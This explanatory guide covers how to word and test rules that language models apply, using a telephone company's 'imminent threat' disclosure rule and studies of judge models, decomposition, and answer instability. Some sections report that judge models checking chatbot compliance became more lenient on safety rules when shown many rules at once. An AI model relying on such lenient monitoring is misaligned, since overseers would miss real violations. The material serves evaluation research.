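An example settles whether the rule applies in one case without requiring a general definition. Clear examples guard against gross misunderstanding. Borderline examples are more useful, since a capable model probably gets the clear cases right anyway. They are also harder to write, because someone has to decide them and be ready to defend the decision.

Examples can also mislead. A reader may take a list of them as complete, and a legal maxim holds that mentioning one thing excludes the others. A model may also rely on an incidental feature. If every example of an imminent threat involves a knife, the model may judge a poisoning less imminent than it is. Pairs of examples that differ in a single fact reduce this risk, such as a man with a knife outside the door and the same man with the same knife in another country.

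The choice of examples matters as much as their wording. ProPublica found that all the clarifications in Lavingia's prompt that responded to past errors dealt with cases in which the models had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia said a colleague had most likely looked at earlier results and complained that the program wasn't "being aggressive enough". Each correction may have been reasonable, but together they could only push the models to flag more contracts, because nobody was collecting cases in which the models had flagged too many.

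The telephone company could do this without meaning to be aggressive. It will hear about it if the agent withholds an address and somebody dies, but a customer whose address went to the police over an empty threat may never find out. A builder who adds an example after every complaint will therefore keep widening "imminent" unless somebody also checks for disclosures the agent should not have made.

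### Choosing the facts and dealing with gaps

Lavingia's program gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. He told ProPublica that he had to use an older model for which the department already had a contract. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information, and procurement experts said that details of diversity programmes rarely appear there. This probably explains why the models flagged very few contracts for involving such programmes, although the prompt told them to.

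He also had the models extract facts, such as contract values, that he could have looked up in public databases. The models valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, but ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said that staff at the department later corrected these errors. A builder can avoid such errors by looking up whatever a database holds, such as the type of record a caller is asking about, and using the model only for questions that need judgment.

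Giving the model too much information can also cause problems. Lavingia's program extracted details from each contract before classifying it, but the extraction prompt already included his instructions for classifying. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model. For the telephone company, the transcript of Tuesday's call is a safer input than the shift supervisor's write-up. The write-up is shorter and clearer, but if it begins "urgent threat to life", the supervisor has already answered the question and the model may only be repeating that answer. The supervisor's wish to have the address sent belongs under operatorRequest(X), not in the question about the threat.

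Some facts will be missing whatever the builder supplies. In one case, Lavingia's program had recorded "not found" in every field, and the model still called the contract munchable because there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". It had treated missing information as evidence that the contract did not involve patient care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves.

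Logicians read such a gap in one of two ways. The closed-world assumption treats anything not recorded as true as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, note that the choice makes no difference for a simple rule whose premises must all hold, because the rule doesn't fire in either case. How the builder phrases the rule, however, matters a great deal. The telephone company's agent must disclose if there is a threat, so it does nothing when evidence of a threat is missing. Lavingia's models were to cancel a contract unless it supported patient care, so a lack of evidence that it did counted towards cancellation. He could have reversed this by having the models flag a contract only if its text showed that the department could do without it.

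Lavingia and the department both defend the program by saying that people reviewed its list afterwards. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output, and that no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. These reviews may well have caught many errors. But staff said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. That email is evidence of the department's habits, not of how it treated his list. The department says it cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica could match at least two dozen of them to the list of more than 2,000, but that doesn't establish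 that the program caused those cancellations. According to GIJN, Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation.

Even a thorough review would not have fixed the question. Reviewers received a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and to overrule an entry they would have had to decide for themselves what "direct patient care" covers. The department could have written down what the phrase covers beforehand and included that in the prompt.

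### Allowing "unclear" as an answer

A model allowed to answer only yes or no will do so even about a contract with no readable details. Allowing "unclear" as an answer lets the builder see which cases are doubtful, but the model may overuse it. If it calls 300 of the company's 1,000 monthly requests unclear, the company still has to decide most of the hard cases itself.

An unclear verdict can also mean two different things. The transcript of Tuesday's call might break off before the caller says when the brother comes home, in which case someone can call her back to ask. Or the transcript might be complete and the term might still not settle the case, so another call won't help. The model's output should indicate which situation applies. The rules should specify what the agent does after an unclear verdict.

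With these choices made, the company's question might look like this:

```
Does this call report an imminent threat to life?

A threat is imminent if waiting for a court order would probably
leave the police too little time to prevent it.

The answer is yes when a man with a knife is outside the caller's door, and no when the same man is in prison abroad. The answer is also yes when a man says he will kill his sister tonight and the caller doubts that he means it.

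Use only the transcript. If it does not mention something, do not
assume that it is true or that it is false.

Answer "yes", "no", "unclear: missing fact" (say which fact)
or "unclear: the definition does not settle it".
```

The third example is a policy decision. It commits the company to sending the police an address because of a threat that even the caller doubts, if the threat is for tonight.

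### One broad question or several narrow ones

The builder can also split the question up, have the model output several small facts, and have the reasoner combine them. Sadowski and Chudziak call this structured decomposition. They first tried it on the hearsay rule, which generally excludes from evidence an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true.

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) includes a case in which a court must decide whether Martin punched James. The evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. The model first identifies the disputed issue, the statement and the claim the statement conveys. It then decides whether each of five points holds: the nod was a statement, it happened out of court, it asserted something, a party is offering it on the disputed issue,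 and it serves to prove that what it asserted is true. If all five hold, the reasoner concludes that the evidence is hearsay.

The first results were poor for most models. In tests of six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 94 or 95 cases, every model was less accurate with plain decomposition than when shown a few solved examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 79.8% with examples to 66.0% with decomposition. Sadowski and Chudziak then added paired opposites, asking the model both whether a statement was made in court and whether it was made out of court. With this change, OpenAI's o1 reached 93.6%, up from 78.7% with examples alone, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell further, to 62.8%.

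The 2026 study used eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and added two tasks. In one, the model decided whether a scientific abstract describes a method as applied to a given task. In the other, it decided whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy was 78.4% with solved examples, 77.6% with step-by-step reasoning, and 80.0% with decomposition and a reasoner. When the model both asserted the small facts and drew the conclusion itself, accuracy was only 73.6%. Paired opposites, which had helped o1 considerably, now lowered accuracy to 77.4%, so builders should retest such techniques whenever the model changes.

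By task, Sadowski and Chudziak report F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yes verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Task | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Small facts, reasoner concludes | Small facts, model concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
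| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Method applied to task | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |

The gain over solved examples is statistically significant only for the second task. On hearsay, step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than decomposition, and the reasoner added almost nothing. Results varied widely by model. On hearsay, o3 gained 17.2 points over solved examples, and Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 16.1.

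Decomposition probably helped so little on hearsay because it did not break up the hardest part of the question. Whether Martin nodded out of court is nearly a plain fact, but whether his nod is a "statement" depends on whether he meant to communicate something, which can be doubtful in borderline cases. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether the evidence is used to prove the truth of what it asserts, because that depends on why a party is offering it. If Arthur said in English that he thought Mary had robbed a bank, his remark is not hearsay when a party offers it only to show that he knew English.

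The other two tasks also kept a vague fact. For scientific abstracts, it was whether a method is "functionally connected" to a task, which the text may only imply. For the eligibility task, the central fact was whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is the original question. Using the reasoner there still improved results by about 20 points over letting the model draw the conclusion. The reasoner had little to combine, so the gain presumably came from giving the model one less chance to make a mistake.

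Splitting the question also changed which mistakes the models made. Average recall rose from 69.0% to 84.7%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 79.4%. With a similar shift, the telephone company would miss fewer threats but send more addresses to the police without good reason.

Decomposition can fail badly when the small facts don't determine the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak tried it on diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms, and it scored an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for solved examples. The models extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can point to several illnesses, so no rule based on them can pick out the right one. "Imminent threat" may have partly the same problem. If the company instead asked whether the call names a victim, whether it gives a time, and whether the person has the means, a man on his way to shoot strangers at a bus station would fail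 the first question. Errors also add up across questions. If the model is right about each fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 86% of cases.

The company can still separate out the factual parts. The model can output the date the brother comes home, and a program can count the days. Whether that is too little time is still as vague as before, but nobody will mistake a calendar error for a disagreement about the vague word.

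### Using disagreement between models to test the wording

The company needs a way to compare its two or three candidate wordings. He et al. propose giving the same cases to several judge models, which are language models that decide whether a rule applies or someone has broken it, and measuring how much they disagree. They took 56 rules from a list that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models, and asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. They screened all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested each remedy on five of the most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations.

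Their measure is entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges says yes, the entropy of the case is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A conversation's score is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. A rule's score is the average over all the conversations.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Dissent was most common, at 94% of conversations, for a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Vagueness may be only part of the reason, because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. The judges could answer only yes or no, and the rule doesn't specify whether a response that doesn't mention equality, such as a recipe, complies. A "does not apply" option might have removed much of the disagreement without changing the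 rule.

One remedy is to keep the rule's wording and prescribe how the judge should interpret it. He and colleagues wrote twelve interpretive approaches, adapted from principles that American courts use to read statutes. Under one, the judge must follow the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore the purpose behind them, while under another it must serve the purpose even when that conflicts with the words. The table gives the average entropy for the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most.

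| Rule, shortened | No approach | Words only | Purpose | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best approach differed from rule to rule. It cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, but a badly chosen approach could make disagreement slightly worse. Permitting fewer readings can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it cannot. If ten readings give yes and two give no, the entropy is 0.65, and keeping one of each raises it to 1. The approach also changes the verdicts. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards reading rules by their purpose, so a builder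 who prescribes no approach is in effect choosing that one.

Rewriting the rule had a much larger effect. For this test, He and colleagues used a single judge, Qwen2.5, which applied each rule under all twelve approaches, and measured how much its verdicts differed. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version of the method, it revised the rule in rounds, and the researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement in each round. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement between verdicts and for staying close to the original text.

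| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy and property | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
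| Minimise long-term risks | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions, of 72% to 95%, measure how much one model's verdicts depend on its instructions, not whether different models agree, so they are not comparable with the reductions from prescribing an approach. The five models disagreed most on the rule about equality, yet it was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5 applied it alone under different approaches. A company that tested the rule's wording in this way on Qwen2.5 alone would have thought the rule was excellent.

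Agreement also doesn't show that the new rule is better. The revisions in the first three rows replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something else. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so judges can disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the new agreement may come from the great majority of ordinary conversations, which the revised rule no longer affects. For each revision in the table, most of the seven people whom He and colleagues asked found no substantial change in meaning, but someone who wanted chatbots to speak out against cruelty might still object.

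The method that selected purely for agreement went further, turning the rule on long-term risks into a demand that every response include at least one original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges would have little to disagree about, because anyone can check a response for a rhyme, but most of the annotators said that the rule's meaning had changed. He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended, and recommend that people review the rewritten rules.

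The telephone company can watch for the same trade on a small scale. Suppose it gives the 40 requests with doubtful threats to five models under each of three wordings, with these invented results:

| Wording of "imminent" | All agree | Four to one | Three to two | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 10 | 14 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Too little time for a court order | 18 | 14 | 8 | 0.45 |
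| Within 24 hours | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 |

The 24-hour wording has by far the lowest entropy, but nine of its 36 unanimous verdicts are a "no" in calls about a killing announced for later in the week. The staff were unsure whether those threats are imminent, and the 24-hour limit would decide all nine without anyone having considered them. Before adopting any wording, the company should write down a few cases on which the people responsible for rule 2 agree, including some that the rule exists to catch, and reject every wording that gets them wrong, however well the models agree on it.

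## Measuring whether the model agrees with itself

Suppose the telephone company settles on the court-order wording, the model answers yes, and the agent sends the address. The customer's lawyer later gives the same model the same transcript and question, and it answers no. The company would struggle to defend the disclosure, even if yes was the better answer.

The company can look for such reversals before a customer finds one. It can repeat the question word for word, reword the case without changing its meaning, and ask again with the other rules included. Each test yields an inconsistency rate, the share of test cases on which two procedures that should agree give different verdicts. Measuring this rate doesn't require knowing the right verdicts, so the company can run these tests before asking anyone to judge a case.

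### Repeating the question

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely candidate and so give the same answer every time.

A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, even at temperature zero. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 questions, asking each question 20 times with identical text and the temperature at zero. The questions came from US federal appeals in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. The study used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the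 names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The models then had to say which party should win. The paper calls a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The cause is uncertain because the companies don't publish how they run their models. One possibility is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order, which can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

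A builder can learn little about current models from these percentages, which were also bound to be high because judges disagree on the questions. The pattern of instability is still useful, though. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, where chance would have produced about 12, so most of the instability was specific to one model. A legal expert who compared opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One of the 24 questions depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", which is a vague predicate.

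One dissenting answer in 20 makes a question unstable under this definition, just as an even split does. A builder also needs to know how lopsided the answers are. If the model says yes in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that two runs disagree is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If the model says yes to Tuesday's call in 70% of runs, two runs disagree 42% of the time. The builder could instead have the model answer five times and take the majority. The majority is then yes with probability

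$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

and two such majorities still disagree about 27% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Runs that say yes | Two runs disagree | Two majorities of 5 disagree | Two majorities of 25 disagree | Five runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 77% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 1% | 59% |
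| 70% | 42% | 27% | 3% | 17% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 26% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |

The last column shows why five matching answers aren't enough to establish that the model is consistent on a case. A model that answers no one time in ten will still give five matching answers 59% of the time, but it will give 20 matching answers only 12% of the time. The company could reasonably run each ordinary request five times, and run each of the 40 requests where the threat is both pivotal and open to doubt at least 20 times.

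Small instabilities also add up when a case needs several verdicts. Suppose applying a larger rule set requires answering six vague questions, and each verdict independently repeats 95% of the time. All six repeat only about 74% of the time ($0.95^6$). At least one verdict changes in the other 26%, although the outcome of the case may not.

### What a majority vote can hide

Voting is a good way to make the verdict consistent. With 25 runs per vote, two majority votes on Tuesday's call would disagree only about 3% of the time, and the company could truthfully claim that its system nearly always gives the same answer. But the model would still answer no in three runs out of ten. The vote reduces these split answers to a plain "yes", which the reasoner then treats like any other fact.

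Setting the temperature to zero can also hide a near-even split between answers. If a model that answers in one word gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, it will say yes every time, apart from the hardware effects above. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in legal interpretation. When a court asks a model whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a park's ban, a single answer can leave out the rival readings that the dispute is about.

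The company can avoid this by storing the split, such as 14 to 6, next to the verdict. A split is only a hint that the case itself is borderline, though, because the unstable questions in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test barely overlapped between models. A unanimous result doesn't prove that the case is clear either.

### Reporting the uncertainty

An inconsistency rate measured on a few dozen cases is a rough estimate, and the company should report it with a range. For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ cases, an approximate 95% interval is

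$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If the model gives mixed answers on 12 of the 40 doubtful threats, the rate is 30%, give or take 14 percentage points. More runs on the same 40 requests would reveal a few more mixed cases, but narrowing the range much would take more requests, because 20 answers about one request are poor evidence about the others. The $n$ in the formula is therefore the number of requests, not the number of answers.

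The split on a single call is also an estimate. If the model says yes in 14 runs out of 20, its long-run share of yes answers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show that the model is divided about Tuesday's call, but not whether it leans clearly towards yes. A hundred runs with the same split would narrow the range to 60% to 78%.

### Judge Newsom's thirty answers

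Some variation in a model's answers is harmless. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reviewed the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence when a robber has "physically restrained" a victim, and the court upheld the increase because its earlier decisions required it. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that those decisions bound the court but wrote separately to argue that they were wrong.

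Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude for its ordinary meaning. Claude's answer changed slightly when he asked again, which worried him, so he asked GPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but he read them all as requiring some tangible force, either bodily contact or a device such as handcuffs.

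Newsom concluded that slight variation need not discredit the models. Chat services add some randomness on purpose, because most users want variety. People asked on the street what "physically restrained" means would also give slightly different answers, but those answers would share a "common core", which he takes to be the ordinary meaning.

This reply is fair for definitions, which can use different examples and still agree in substance, but not for classification, where a yes and a no about the same case contradict each other. Newsom notes in a footnote that he asked what the phrase means, not whether anyone was physically restrained on the facts of the case. Courts disagree on that second question. In a separate opinion, Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun and an order, and four besides the Eleventh Circuit that do not.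 To measure how consistently a model answers that question, someone would have to describe the robbery and ask for a verdict 30 times.

The comparison with people in the street also has a weakness. People's answers differ partly because they use the word differently, while ten runs of one model differ because of chance in how it generates text. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes later experiments in which a researcher named Chen, inspired by Newsom's writing, put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A colleague summarized the results as showing that models do not currently interpret texts the way people do.

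### Changing the words but not the meaning

Callers describe the same facts in different words. One might say that the customer "swore he'd kill his brother when he gets in on Friday", and another that he "has promised to kill his brother, who comes home on Friday". The model should give the same verdict in both cases.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) shows two legal cases in which an early model changed its classification when one fact was reworded and the others stayed the same. The researchers had a language model do the rewording and told it to keep exactly the same information and the same formal style.

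Jonathan Choi tried many more wordings in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), he began with five contract disputes and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, rewording the scenario, the question and the disputed term. He then compared the probabilities that the model under test gave to the two possible answers. This measure is more sensitive than counting verdicts because it also detects changes that don't alter the answer, such as a drop in the probability of yes from 90% to 55%. *Prompting from the bench*, which varied questions about insurance policies in controlled steps, treats both sets of results as reasons for caution about using models to interpret law.

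Choi's 10,000 paraphrases are strong evidence about the five disputes they cover, but weak evidence about legal questions in general, just as repeated runs can't replace new cases. It is also hard to be sure that every paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Changing "imminent" to "immediate", for example, makes the question stricter, so a different verdict would be correct. The company would do better to use about ten versions of each transcript, after two people have read them and agreed that the meaning is the same.

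Scoring can also create false alarms. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring may inflate estimates of how sensitive models are to wording, because it marks correct answers as wrong when their format is unexpected. If the company's program accepts only the bare word "yes", a rewording that leads the model to write "Yes, because the brother arrives on Friday" would look like a changed verdict. The program should recognise such answers, and the company should keep a separate count of those the program can't read.

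A single run for each wording would also mix up two causes, since the verdict might have changed anyway. So each wording needs several runs. Suppose the company tries ten versions of Tuesday's transcript. With five of them the model says yes in 90% of runs, and with the other five in 50%. The overall share is 70%, as before. If the company picks a version at random for each run, two runs disagree 42% of the time, but two runs with the same version disagree only 34% of the time on average:

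$$\frac{2(0.9)(0.1) + 2(0.5)(0.5)}{2} = 0.34$$

The wording accounts for the other eight percentage points. Running ten versions five times each takes 50 calls to the model per request, or 2,000 for the 40 doubtful threats. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the share for any one version, but the average over all 40 requests will show whether wording matters much.

If it does, the company should find out which words cause this. Perhaps the five versions with more yes verdicts all contain "swore", which the model may treat as a sign of resolve. The company could then decide whether an oath should count for more than a promise and put the answer in its definition.

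### Judging a rule alone and among others

So far the company has asked about the threat on its own. It could save money by putting all its rules into one prompt and asking for every verdict at once, but that may change the verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on six judge models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and four open models from the Olmo, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Muse Glimmer families. It used 57 rules shortened from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, such as "Be warm", "Do not lie" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

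The test used 500 scenarios, each with a user's message and a chatbot's response. The judge had to say whether the response broke the rules, answering yes, no or unsure. In one procedure it saw all 57 rules and gave an overall verdict, and in the other it judged each rule in a separate call. The researchers ran every call five times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results.

To compare the procedures, they score yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. A judge is inconsistent on a scenario $s$ if

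$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

where $C$ is the full set of rules, $Y_C(s)$ is the overall verdict and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ is the separate verdict on rule $c_i$. The maximum expresses the idea that breaking one rule breaks the set. If any separate verdict is yes, the overall verdict should be yes. If none is yes but at least one is unsure, it should be unsure. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged a response that gave a parent dosing figures for a child's melatonin and said "I'd probably try it". Asked only about the rule against regulated advice, the model found a violation. Given all 57 rules, it found none.

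The inconsistency rate was between roughly 10% and 30% with two rules, and it rose to between 40% and 80% with all 57. The inconsistency came from changes in the models' verdicts on individual rules, not from errors in combining them. When Liao and colleagues made a judge list a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

Depending on the model, the share of scenarios judged to be violations differed significantly between the two procedures for 65% to 79% of the rules. In almost all of these cases, the share was lower when the judge saw the full set. Many of the largest drops were on matters of style, such as warmth or brevity, but judges were also more lenient on rules that matter for safety. All six were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given. Liao and colleagues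 also list the rule about imminent harm, which is at the Model Spec's highest level of authority, among those judged more leniently, but at least one judge found significantly more violations of it when shown the full set.

Part of the growth in disagreement as rules are added may be arithmetic. If no rule has been broken and each verdict has an independent 2% chance of being a false alarm under either procedure, the two procedures will disagree on about 8% of scenarios with two rules and 43% with 57, even though the model reads every rule in the same way. Random errors can't explain the leniency, because they would raise the number of violations as often as they lowered it. The leniency is therefore better evidence than the growth in disagreement that surrounding rules affect how a model reads each one.

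### Whether the surrounding rules should matter

A verdict is lenient only relative to a stricter one, and the stricter one isn't always better. In one scenario, a user who feels that nothing is real asks for proof of being alive. The chatbot suggests several physical tests, including gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle, and advises the user to see a professional if the feeling persists. Gemma found a violation when it judged only the rule about imminent harm, reasoning at length that a vulnerable person might choke and that the harm would be immediate. When it was given all the rules, it cited the calming techniques and the advice to get help, and found no violation. Many people would agree with the second verdict. A model given only one rule may find a violation on weak grounds.

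Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that surrounding rules may properly change what a rule means. Lawyers read a statute as a whole and prefer readings that make its provisions fit together. The researchers object to this happening inside a model without being made explicit. Law usually settles such interactions openly, for example by stating that federal law overrides state law, and the researchers want people who write rules for AI systems to do the same.

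In a system with priority rules, judging each predicate alone also avoids counting the same concern twice. The telephone company already weighed privacy against life when it ranked rule 2 above rule 1, which protects personal data. If the model is given both rules and becomes less likely to find an imminent threat because an address is private, the system counts privacy again. If the company wants "imminent" in rule 2 to be read more strictly for the sake of privacy, it can write that into the definition, where readers will see it.

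### Attempts to make the verdicts match

Asking the judge to be thorough gave mixed results. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first simply asked about the full set of rules, the second encouraged the judge to go through the rules one by one, and the third required a written verdict on each. Requiring written verdicts made Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, but made Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent.

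Training had a larger effect on Gemma, the one model for which Liao and colleagues report it in detail. They used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma when its overall verdict matched what its earlier verdicts on single rules implied. On new scenarios, its inconsistency rate fell from 71% to 38%. Gemma changed 36% of its overall verdicts and under 4% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had mostly learned to make the overall verdict follow from the single ones. Liao and colleagues say that training the single verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid, so somebody still has to choose which kind of verdict to trust.

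Liao and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and rewrote the rules. In RuleForge, one language model revises the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for scenarios that are still doubtful. They ran it ten times and kept the two most successful rewrites. With these, Gemma became consistent on 18% and 21% of the new scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on about 4% of those where it had been consistent. Both rewrites added rules about which rule takes precedence in a conflict and when exemptions apply. Like He and colleagues, they want people to check the rewritten rules.

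The benefit of stating priorities was less clear for the five levels of rules in OpenAI's actual Model Spec. When the researchers put these levels in the prompt, three judges became more consistent, two became less consistent and one didn't change significantly. Even when the overall verdict only had to reflect violations of top-level rules, every judge was inconsistent on more than 20% of scenarios. A separate reasoner doesn't have this problem, because it applies the order of priority exactly.

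The full test is expensive. Five runs of 57 separate verdicts on 500 scenarios come to 142,500 calls for each model. The telephone company needs far fewer, since it only has to compare one question asked alone with the same question asked among three rules. Suppose it takes the majority of five runs on each of the 40 doubtful threats, with these invented results:

| Verdict alone | Verdict among all three rules | Requests |
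|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 15 |
| yes | no | 9 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| no | no | 14 |

The inconsistency rate is 11 out of 40, or 28%, plus or minus 14 percentage points. Some of these changes would have happened even without the other rules, so the company needs a baseline. If it asks the question alone in a fresh set of five runs and 4 of the 40 majorities change, the other rules probably account for about seven of the 11 changes. Nine of the 11 changes were towards no. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The company therefore has a reason to test more requests, but it can't yet be sure that the other rules make the model stricter about threats. In the meantime, it can keep asking about the threat alone.

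### Consistent and wrong

A model that answered no to every question would pass all of these tests with an inconsistency rate of zero, but the agent would never send the police an address, even to save a life. Real models can make mistakes just as consistently, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the spacecraft questions that Simpson and colleagues repeated.

In the legal test, too, stability didn't go with better answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared the models' answers with the courts' decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the most stable model, agreed with the court 52.9% of the time, GPT-4o 53.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4%. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

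Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that two of the models did slightly better than chance and one did worse, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin would be right for 10,000 independent answers per model, but each model gave 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine questions in ten, so its results provide little more information than 500 independent answers would. Its margin is therefore about four points, too wide to distinguish its performance from chance, and the same is probably true of the other two models.

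A score near 50% is also hard to interpret as accuracy, because these cases were difficult for the courts too. Whenever a model's answer differed from the court's decision, it matched the dissenting judge's view.

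## Comparing the model with people when there may be no single right answer

The judges in those appeals split two to one, but the majority decided who won, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had an official answer to compare the models' answers with. The telephone company has no court ruling on whether a threat made on Tuesday to act on Friday is imminent. The usual substitute for a ruling is to ask several people about each case, treat the majority's answer as correct and count how often the model gives the same answer.

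Scoring a model against the majority's answer works for clear cases. If ten people read a call about a man with a knife outside the door and all ten say yes, a model that says no has made a mistake. But if the ten split six to four in favor of yes on Tuesday's call, this scoring discards the four dissenting answers. A model that says no loses as many marks as it would in the knife case, although four of the ten people agree with it.

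An accuracy score treats a miss on a call where everyone agreed as no worse than a miss on a call where people were split. Suppose two models each match the panel's majority on 90 calls out of 100, so both score 90%. The first misses ten calls on which the panel was unanimous, and the second misses ten on which it split six to four. The first model is dangerous, but the second may be as sensible as anyone on the panel.

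### Choosing the panel

The alternative is to have a panel of people judge the same cases independently, keep all their answers, and compare the model's answers with the spread of theirs. The panel members should get the same transcript, definition and examples as the model, but not the model's verdict, which might sway them.

Who should sit on the panel depends on why the word is in the rule. In Colorado, words in an insurance policy normally have their plain and ordinary meaning, which experts in insurance contracts don't determine, according to *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article for the state's lawyers. A panel for a Colorado insurance dispute should therefore consist of ordinary speakers rather than underwriters, who know the trade better but would be answering a different question. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that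 polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle what words ordinarily mean.

Under the telephone company's definition, "imminent" means that waiting for a court order would probably leave the police too little time. Police officers know better than customers how long it takes to find a man or warn his brother. But they have no special knowledge of how much doubt a company should tolerate before it gives away someone's address, and customers have a better claim to be heard on that because the addresses are theirs. The company could ask both groups and report their answers separately. If it merged them, a call on which every officer said yes and every customer said no would look like one on which each group was split.

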